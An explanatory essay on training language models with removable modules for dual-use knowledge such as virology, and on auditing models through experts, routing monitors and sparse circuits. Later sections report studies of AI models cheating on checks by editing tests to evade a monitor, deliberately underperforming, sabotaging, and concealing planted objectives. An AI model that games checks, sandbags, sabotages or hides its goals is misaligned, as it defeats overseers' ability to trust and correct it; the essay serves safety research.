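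Filtering depends heavily on the quality of the labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier misses 2% of hazardous biology text, and that only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Filtering with this classifier removed over 8% of the training data. Each filtered pretraining run also produces only one version of a model, so a developer who wants to switch four subjects on or off for different customers needs $2^4 = 16$ runs, one for each combination.

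### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to control which parts of a network learn from which text. Training relies on backpropagation, which starts from the prediction error and works backwards to find how much each neuron contributed to it. For a neuron $v$, it adds up the effects that $v$ has through each later neuron $u$ that it feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies every term in that sum by a weight $\alpha$, which depends on the text $z$:

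$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}(z)\, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

$L$ is the prediction error, and the tildes mark derivatives altered by the weights $\alpha$. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. Suppose a neuron feeds two later neurons and the two terms are 0.3 and 0.5. The ordinary derivative is 0.8, but setting the first $\alpha$ to 0 for virology text reduces it to 0.5, and setting both to 0 reduces it to 0, so the neuron learns nothing from that text.

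Only the backward pass changes, so the model can still use everything it has learned about grammar or chemistry to predict a virology text. Training on that text updates only the chosen parameters.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. These stories made up 20% of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed selected tokens in the forest stories to those neurons during training, and then deleted the neurons. Finally, they fine-tuned the model very briefly on other stories, which repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

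When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the most robust to retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering. The post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports that with half the forest stories labelled, gradient routing raised the error on forest stories by about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for filtering. Gradient routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text that Cloud and colleagues routed.

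They also tried the method on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first raised the model's error more on general web text (by 1.94 nats) than on text related to biological weapons (1.69 nats). After brief retraining on general text to repair the damage, and then on two hazardous examples, the error was still 0.18 nats above its original level on the hazardous text and 0.03 nats above it on general text. These increases correspond to falls of about 17% and 3% in the typical probability of the correct token. The method therefore removed something specific to biology, but not very much, and two examples are a very small test of whether the model can relearn it.

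### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues improved on this with selective gradient masking (SGTM). The original method blocks gradients partway back through the network, which also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers. SGTM runs backpropagation normally, then discards the updates that labelled text would make to the general parameters. It does this in every layer, whereas the original method left some layers and weights unprotected from these updates.

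Before training, the developer sets aside a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in each layer as the removable part. During training, the developer treats three kinds of text differently.

| Training text | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target, such as biology | All | Removable part only |
| Labelled as safe | General parameters only | General parameters only |
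| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer deletes the removable part by setting it to zero. This part was already switched off whenever the model read safe text during training, so the general parameters learned to work without it, and deletion does not put the model in an unfamiliar state.

### Absorption

Much of what the model learns from unlabelled biology articles ends up in the removable part, even though these articles can change any parameter. Cloud and colleagues named this effect absorption and proposed that it happens in three steps.

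1. Labelled text creates features in the removable part that are useful for the whole subject, such as a feature for infection.
2. When the model reads an unlabelled text on the same subject, these features are active and already help to predict it.
3. The remaining error is smaller, so there is less pressure on the general parameters to learn the same thing.

Filtering has no such mechanism, so if a hazardous article gets past the filter, the model can only learn it in its ordinary parameters.

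Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the capability to remove. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, deleted the removable part of the model after training, and worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to predict Spanish as well as the remaining model did. With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, an ordinary model would need 965,000. Leakage is the second number divided by the first, which here is 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for filtering.

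Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, and in the largest model it stayed below 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text had no label. Shilov and colleagues also found that unlabelled Spanish text produced relatively larger updates in the removable part than in the general parameters, even with no masking, as the absorption account predicts.

Spanish is an easy target because it shares few words with English. Leakage could be much higher for virology, where the general parameters already hold a lot of relevant biology.

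A module can also absorb knowledge the developer wants to keep. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Sacramento" but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida". A module trained on text labelled as virology might absorb immunology in the same way, and deleting the module would then damage both.

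### Relearning biology

In their most realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text according to Wikipedia's topic classifier. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

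The compute penalty measures the loss of ability. A penalty of 5% means that ordinary training would have reached the same prediction error with 5% less compute.

| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general subjects | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
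| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The last column gives the amount of biology text that restored each model to the level of an unfiltered one. After ordinary unlearning with RMU, 13 million tokens were enough. Relearning after SGTM took two thirds as much biology text as the original training set, which contained about 137 million tokens of it. This is close to the durability standard of having to learn the subject from scratch.

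SGTM's penalty on general subjects was equivalent to losing about 5–6% of the training compute. The filters' penalties were negative because the filtered models used the compute saved on biology to train on other text. SGTM's loss of knowledge in related subjects is more serious. It lost much more medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the weak filter did, perhaps partly because the removable part absorbed some of it.

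SGTM's relearning might be slower only because the model is weaker. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their error on general subjects was slightly above SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weak-filter model. SGTM's error on biology fell faster at the start, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

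The same model was poorly suited to access control, because its penalty on biology was 85% even with the removable part switched on. Vetted researchers would have received a model that knew little biology. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the removable part and let biology text update some shared weights, the penalty fell to 30% with the part on and was still 88% with it off.

### Several modules in one model

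Roland and colleagues designed their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), for access control from the start. It adds several small feed-forward modules to each layer of a dense transformer, one for each sensitive subject, alongside a large core block that is always on. If $E_1$ is the core block and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the modules, the layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

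where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM has no router. During training the data labels set the switches, and afterwards the developer sets them. The training rule has two parts.

- On virology text, the core and the virology module both make the prediction. The module always learns from the text, and the core and the other shared parameters learn from it only some of the time.
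- On general text, the core always learns. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module is also on and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with modules both on and off.

The share of virology batches that update the model's general weights controls how separate the virology module is. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen during training on virology text, but in Roland and colleagues' main experiment, half of the labelled virology batches updated them.

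### Reading the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They record how the error of an ordinary model, the baseline, falls during training on all the data. For any other model, they find the training step at which the baseline had the same error, then divide by the length of the full run:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

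$L(s)$ is the baseline's error after $s$ steps, so $L^{-1}$ gives the number of steps the baseline needs to reach a given error. The two values of $\ell$ are the final errors of the tested model and the baseline. Suppose the baseline's error on virology text is 3.1 nats after 6,000 steps and 2.9 nats when training ends at 10,000 steps. If the tested model has an error of 3.1 nats with its virology module off, its compute ratio is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6.

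A ratio of 0.6 does not mean that the model kept 60% of its virology knowledge. Error falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so that ratio can correspond to a small difference in error, in this case 0.2 nats. The ratio is best compared with the filtered model's ratio. Zero is not a realistic target because much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which a filtered model also learns.

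For example, in a test on children's stories with 48 labelled topics, Roland and colleagues made four of the topics removable in models with 26 million parameters. The table also includes low-rank adapters, an unlearning method called MaxEnt, and an older modular design called DEMix.

| Method | General topics | Topics switched on | Topics switched off | Off, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
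| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM is within 0.03 of filtering in every column. MaxEnt's removal almost vanished after a little retraining. GRAM's removal also looks sensible in the text it generates. Given a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring sound outside his home, the model continued with a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

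The same setting shows a trade-off between a better module and a cleaner removal. When text on the removable topics never updated the core, the ratio was 0.69 for topics switched off and 0.88 for topics switched on. When it always updated the core, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 1.04. In this second case, the ratio for topics switched off reached 0.97 after relearning, so hardly any of the removal survived.

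### Four dual-use subjects

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a specialized or private codebase. They included general scientific papers in the core data so that the modules wouldn't just learn how papers are formatted.

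With a module off, GRAM's performance on that module's subject was close to that of a model trained on filtered data. With the virology module on, its ratio on virology was about 0.98. GRAM took one training run to produce the five versions compared, one with no modules and one for each subject, while filtering took five runs.

Roland and colleagues then repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data with model size. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. For both methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew, meaning that larger models fell further behind the baseline when a subject was missing. But the baseline also improves with size, and Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. A developer worried about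 what a model can do for an attacker therefore needs an absolute measure rather than the compute ratio.

Resistance to relearning also improved with model size, but the test became easier to pass because the attack always used the same 512 passages from each subject, about half a million tokens. That is roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training text on each subject, but only 0.2% of the largest model's. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on filtered models used nearly 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues describe their attack as a model of a limited adversary, and they did not measure how much text would fully restore a subject. The evidence for durability is therefore more thorough for SGTM, although it comes from a much smaller model.

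### Missing labels

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when Roland and colleagues discarded half of the labels, in models with 400 million parameters. Filtering has to treat unlabelled text as ordinary text, whereas GRAM turned on every module for unlabelled text and let all the parameters learn from it. With all four modules then turned off, GRAM's average ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, meaning it predicted sensitive text about as well as the baseline had after 60% of its training. The ratio for filtering was 0.85. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

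This fits the absorption account, although Roland and colleagues have not tested the mechanism directly. Discarding half the labels differs from the mistakes a real classifier makes. A classifier is most likely to miss unusual cases, such as a laboratory method described in a history article, which may also be the cases a virology module is least likely to absorb. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

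### Low-rank adapters

A simpler method did nearly as well in several tests. A developer can pretrain a model on filtered data, freeze it, and use LoRA to train one low-rank adapter for each sensitive subject. These adapters are additions to the weights, called low-rank because each is the product of two thin matrices. Removing an adapter restores the filtered model exactly, because the shared weights were never trained on labelled text.

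On the four dual-use subjects, adapters matched GRAM on removal, retention and resistance to relearning, and stayed close to filtering's results in models of up to 5 billion parameters. In a separate test with 100-million-parameter models, the results depended on whether the removable parts learned during pretraining or afterwards, and it made little difference whether those parts were feed-forward modules or adapters.

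GRAM did better than adapters in two situations. When several adapters were on at once, they interfered with one another and performance fell on every subject, whereas GRAM performed the same on virology with one module on as with all four. When half of the labels were missing, adapters did no better than filtering (0.85), because the unlabelled text had already trained the shared model. Roland and colleagues suspect that their setup favoured adapters, which may lack the capacity to learn from much larger amounts of text. A developer with good labels who needs only one sensitive subject at a time might reasonably choose adapters, since they leave pretraining unchanged apart from the filtering.

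### Modules for subjects and for sources

GRAM's always-active core solves a problem that limited DEMix. In DEMix, which Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2021, each subject has its own expert in every layer, and only that expert runs on the subject's text. With no shared feed-forward block, an expert for a rare subject has to learn basic language from very little data. Roland and colleagues attribute DEMix's poor scores on the children's stories to this. DEMix also has trouble with missing labels. When Cloud and colleagues left some forest stories unlabelled, deleting the forest expert made the model better at predicting forest stories, because the general expert had been trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories.

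Other designs organize modules by data source. FlexOlmo (Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives each data source its own expert module in an MoE model, so developers can easily withdraw a source's data by deleting its module. But Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) argue in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that such designs need more parameters for every new source and prevent the model from learning jointly across sources. These designs are also poorly suited to removing hazardous knowledge. If ten publishers supply virology papers, deleting one publisher's module leaves what the model learned from the other nine.

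Ghosal and colleagues' own method, called NULLs, can handle millions of sources. Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each source has 100 randomly chosen neurons from the pool, which are on only when the model processes that source. Two sources share an average of $100 \times 100 / 8{,}000 = 1.25$ pool neurons, so they interfere little. A fact that appears in only one source tends to be stored in that source's neurons, while facts that many sources repeat are stored in the shared ones.

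Researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Switching off an article's neurons removed most facts found only in that article and preserved facts that other articles also contained, much like retraining without the article. This is ideal for a copyright claim, but for a hazard described in thousands of papers, it would leave the widely repeated knowledge in place. To remove that knowledge, the developer would have to group those papers into one source, which again requires subject labels.

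| Method | What the labels identify | Training needed to switch four subjects or sources on and off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Subject | 16 pretraining runs | The model learns whatever the filter misses |
| Low-rank adapters | Subject | One filtered run, then four adapters | Adapters interfere when combined |
| DEMix | Subject | One run | Rare subjects get weak experts |
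| FlexOlmo | Source | A separate module for each source | Other sources may hold the same knowledge |
| NULLs | Source | One run | Widely repeated knowledge stays in the shared neurons |
| GRAM | Subject | One run | Labelled text may also train the core |

SGTM is missing from the table because Shilov and colleagues tested it with only one removable subject at a time.

### Objections

A reader of *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* objected that leading developers care most about performance, where filtering has the advantage. A 5–6% penalty is large for a frontier training run but small compared with the cost of pretraining a second model. The case for modules is strongest when a developer needs several versions of a model or cannot label the data well. A developer with an accurate classifier who wants a single public model has little reason to prefer a module.

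Another reader worried that virology knowledge would leak into the layers before the removable part, because gradients pass back through that part to reach them. SGTM prevents this for labelled text by discarding that text's updates to the general parameters in every layer. GRAM allows this leakage whenever labelled text updates the core, which helps explain why removal weakened as those updates became more frequent.

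More fundamentally, these methods only work for hazards that someone foresaw. Proud and Fram wanted to remove dangerous capabilities discovered in a finished model, but a model trained with GRAM has no module for a capability that nobody anticipated. Developers could guard against this by creating many modules. In the children's stories, increasing the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 made removal only slightly less effective. But each new subject needs labelled data, and any knowledge it shares with wanted subjects remains entangled regardless of the training method.

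Nearly all the evidence also comes from prediction error on text. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that tests based on prediction error may miss something important. A modest rise in error on virology papers might accompany a large drop in the ability to plan an experiment, or hardly any drop. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models have been tested much more directly for hazardous knowledge, so the evidence for filtering is still stronger.

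### Modules after pretraining

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Nobody knows whether GRAM's modules would stay separate through this stage, which Roland and colleagues say could either reinforce or erode the separation. For example, if a developer left every module on while teaching the model to answer questions, the core might learn to reproduce some of what the virology module contributes. The developer could turn the modules off instead, but then the virology module might not work well with the finished assistant.

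The closest evidence comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which applied gradient routing during post-training to stop models from cheating at tasks. It added two adapters to each model, one to keep and one to delete. Whenever an automatic monitor caught the model cheating, only the adapter marked for deletion learned from that attempt.

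In one task, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return each solution with a test that checked it. The monitor could detect only one way of cheating, which was to replace the test with one that always passes. When Ward and colleagues penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to removing part of the test, which the monitor could not detect, and did so in about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Deleting one adapter reduced all forms of cheating to nearly zero. When cheating was impossible, the model without that adapter solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Without routing, deleting the same adapter left a cheating rate of about 22%.

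This result is encouraging for training with imperfect labels, because the monitor's errors were systematic. It also shows that gradient routing can work in larger models than those Roland and colleagues trained. But Ward and colleagues created their adapters in post-training and used them to remove a habit learned there, so the result does not show that a virology module from pretraining would survive post-training. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any of its Claude models and says it is not sure it ever will.

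## Auditing a model through its modules

An auditor may learn something from a model's parts even if, like most models in use, it has no labelled modules to switch off. The auditor might be asking any of three questions.

- What does this module do?
- Which modules produced this answer?
- Does the model lack a particular capability or motive?

An auditor has to check the whole model only when claiming that it lacks something. In the invented eight-expert model, two separate pairs of experts store knowledge of virology. An auditor could examine expert 1 alone and correctly report that it has learned virology. The auditor could also examine only experts 1 and 2 on one answer and show that they contributed to it. But to report that the model has no knowledge of virology, the auditor has to rule out all eight experts, the attention weights and any combination of them.

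Motives are even harder to audit through modules than capabilities are. An auditor can test for virology knowledge with a virology exam, but a motive may affect behaviour only in rare situations and may not have a module of its own. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An auditor who recorded which parts of that model were active while it wrote recipes would probably not find this bias.

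### From labels to mismatches

For an MoE model, an audit could go as follows.

1. Label each expert, using the passages in which it has the largest effect and the tokens that its output makes more likely.
2. Check each label by ablation. Switching off the expert should hurt the model on text that fits the label, more than switching off other experts in the same layer does, and should do little harm elsewhere.
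3. Record the routing while people use the model, and work out which experts it normally uses for each subject.
4. Read the conversations in which the experts don't match the subject.

*The Expert Strikes Back* labelled hundreds of experts but checked the labels with a weaker test than ablation. It estimated how much each expert directly adds to the score of a predicted word, which leaves out any effects that pass through later layers. The paper recommends treating the labels as tentative, checking them with ablations and unfamiliar kinds of text, and not relying on interpretability alone as a guarantee of safety. Lasy and colleagues wrote labels that cover several unrelated topics per expert, but even these scored only 0.49 and 0.60 out of 1, in two models, at predicting when the router would choose the expert.

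The last step follows Wang and colleagues' suggestion to look for mismatches in EMO, such as a mathematics answer that strongly activates creative-writing experts. They proposed this as future work and it remains untested, so nobody knows how many problems it would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

Some mismatches will be harmless. The user may have asked for a proof in verse, or the problem may be about a novelist's royalties. Expert use can also change with the stage of the model's reasoning. *Beyond the Trace* (2026) reports that expert use in two Qwen models indicated which stage the reasoning had reached and tracked a separate measure of the model's reasoning state, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.83. A change of experts halfway through an answer may therefore only mean that the model has moved from, say, planning to checking.

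A dangerous answer can also have normal routing. If a user asks how to make a virus more infectious and the model explains it, the virology experts should be active, so looking for mismatches can only catch misbehaviour that draws on an unexpected subject.

### What routing records leave out

Routing records contain no information about attention. They are also uninformative about shared experts, such as EMO's, because these experts process every token, so their use never looks unusual.

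A record of which expert ran also doesn't show what the expert did. Suppose an expert has one neuron for viral replication and another for herbs and spices, and the router gives the expert a weight of 0.4 on both a token from a virology paper and one from a recipe. The two records are identical even though the expert did different things. Lasy and colleagues think this is common, because an expert that handles several unrelated topics can apply a separate transformation to each. Recording the size of the expert's output would help a little, since an expert can be selected and still contribute almost nothing. Recording its neurons' activations would help more, but an auditor would have far more data to store and interpret.

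Even when a routing record contains useful information, the model may not be using it. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) asked nine MoE models to judge whether a step in a worked solution was correct. In the eight models with recordings, a simple classifier using the router's scores distinguished right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.88. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5.) With only the weights of the selected experts, the AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. A classifier given only the words of the step reached 0.74, so a log of selected experts may add little to reading the text.

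Du and colleagues then kept the solution fixed and replaced the router's scores with scores recorded on another solution. If routing carried the verdict, scores from a wrong step should push the models towards "incorrect" more than scores from a right step do. Replacing the scores in every layer shifted the judgement in all nine models, but whether the scores came from a right or a wrong step made a reliable difference in only one. The step's correctness made a difference in five models when the researchers instead replaced the experts' outputs in a single layer, and in eight when they replaced the hidden state.

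To find out which modules produced an answer, an auditor has to change them and see whether the answer changes. Finding a pattern in the routing doesn't show that the pattern caused the answer.

### Alarms and base rates

*RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor based on expert use, meant to let a regulator check for harmful requests without seeing anyone's text. The monitor measures how many processor threads each expert uses while a model reads a prompt, which closely follows the number of tokens the expert receives. In four MoE models, its AUROC was above 0.91 on sets of harmful prompts not used to train it. In a separate privacy test, an attacker with the same measurements could not recover any exact names or dates from medical prompts, but could partly predict some broad details, such as the severity of an illness.

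The monitor reads prompts before the model has answered, so it detects what users ask for, not the model's goals or behaviour. It adds up small differences across many experts, so it doesn't depend on finding a "harm module". *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) found only modest differences in expert use between the two kinds of prompt, and no small fixed set of experts that explained harmful behaviour.

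Lv and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a harmless version, so about half of their prompts were harmful. In real use the share is tiny, so a larger fraction of alarms are false. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and $999{,}900 \times 0.01 = 9{,}999$ false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are right.

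| Alarm (invented) | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two alarms of the first kind, both required | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The last row assumes that the two alarms make independent errors. A routing monitor and a text classifier might both wrongly flag the same crime novel, in which case combining them would help less.

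At a fixed threshold, Lv and colleagues' monitor correctly classified between 85% and 98% of prompts in the unseen sets. If harmful and harmless prompts were equally numerous, the published scores imply that it flagged about 22.5% of the harmless ones in the worst case. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 225,000 false alarms. The rate in ordinary use might be lower, because most conversations look much less like harmful requests than the paired prompts did.

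An auditor can still use a weak alarm to choose which conversations to read. Reading all 10,089 conversations flagged by the 1% alarm turns up 90 of the 100 harmful ones, while reading the same number at random would turn up about one on average.

### Models trained to have readable parts

Auditors might do better with a model whose structure is easier to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to build such models by training small ones on Python code with nearly all the weights forced to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models, so each neuron has only a few connections.

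They then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each of 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, with every other part of the model held at its average activity. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

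The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes double marks from single ones, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the string. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so most of their connections are not used for this task.

Another circuit was more useful for auditing because understanding it allowed Gao and colleagues to predict a failure. The model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

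Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and they are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Explaining each of three circuits took about a day of a researcher's work. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the ability of frontier models. They have tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that changing an interpretable part of the sparse model produces the corresponding change in the dense model, but the results are preliminary.

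A small, readable circuit can also misrepresent how the full model works. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tested the circuit search on a nonsense task: following a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Some nodes also functioned differently in the reduced model than in the full model. Drori set the discarded nodes to zero instead of to their average, which may have made the problem worse. The paper concludes that the search is flawed, but does not conclude that the training is. The prediction about long lists is stronger evidence than circuit size because Gao and colleagues tested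 it on the full model.

Even reliable circuits for a few tasks would fall far short of explaining the whole model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when a single weight matters. They tested the rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and checking whether the model's predictions were preserved. On new text, the rules held up for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training makes a large difference, but an auditor who can explain only 15% of the weights cannot tell which capabilities the model lacks.

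### Searching for planted objectives

Auditing exercises test whether investigators can find something that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit flaws in its training rewards and to conceal this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. They also describe an exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators could not identify deliberately underperforming models from inputs and outputs alone. This matters for any claim that a model lacks a capability, because the model may be hiding it.

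*AuditBench* has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with one extra tool at a time, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if at least one was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity were less useful. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four points on the models most strongly trained not to confess.

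Internal tools did help in some cases. One group of models was biased against AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in only one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight when it could see features from a sparse autoencoder, some of which concerned AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 when it could choose the opening words of the audited model's replies and another model suggested varied prompts.

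Some failures may be due to the benchmark. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models, and only seven showed their supposed behaviour often enough to pass a preregistered check. The paper's own auditing method worked on all seven.

Anthropic has tested the audit it carries out before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged individual acts of sabotage by the other two, but these didn't stand out among the other transcripts.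 Average routing records could hide rare behaviour in the same way. The saboteurs also made no effort to avoid detection, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the audit would work on a model that does.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that had arisen naturally. For example, a model misread a short program because two of the program's parameters were named "max" and "min". Another AI model was asked to predict whether a given change to the prompt, such as renaming the parameters, would change the behaviour. Three tools that read internal activity did not improve its predictions, though all three had helped in earlier exercises with planted behaviours. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between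 them. Routing records may well have the same weakness. The study did not allow ablation or other interventions, which might have revealed the connection.

None of these exercises appears to have given auditors expert labels or routing records. *AuditBench* could not have done so, because its models are dense. So it is unknown whether experts help an auditor find a hidden objective. Researchers could test this by planting objectives in EMO and giving only half of the auditing teams access to its routing. They should plant the objectives in several ways, since a change to the attention weights might barely change which experts the model uses.

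### Claims an auditor can make now

| Claim | What module-level evidence supports | What should accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| This expert handles a certain kind of text | A tentative description | Ablation with matched controls, and tests on unfamiliar text |
| This expert helped to produce this answer | A list of candidates | Repeating the prompt with the expert switched off or its output replaced |
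| Something is wrong in this conversation | A reason to read it | The expected number of false alarms, and a second check that uses the text |
| The model lacks this capability | Very little | Questions in several formats, and fine-tuning to bring out hidden ability |
| The model has no hidden motive | Very little | A behavioural audit, tested on models with planted motives |

For the last two claims, the auditor should also report how hard they looked. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 transcripts, there is still a 12% chance that none of 2,100 transcripts will show it. A practical check is to plant a similar behaviour in a copy of the model and give both versions to auditors who don't know which is which. If they miss the planted behaviour, finding nothing in the original is weak evidence that it is safe.
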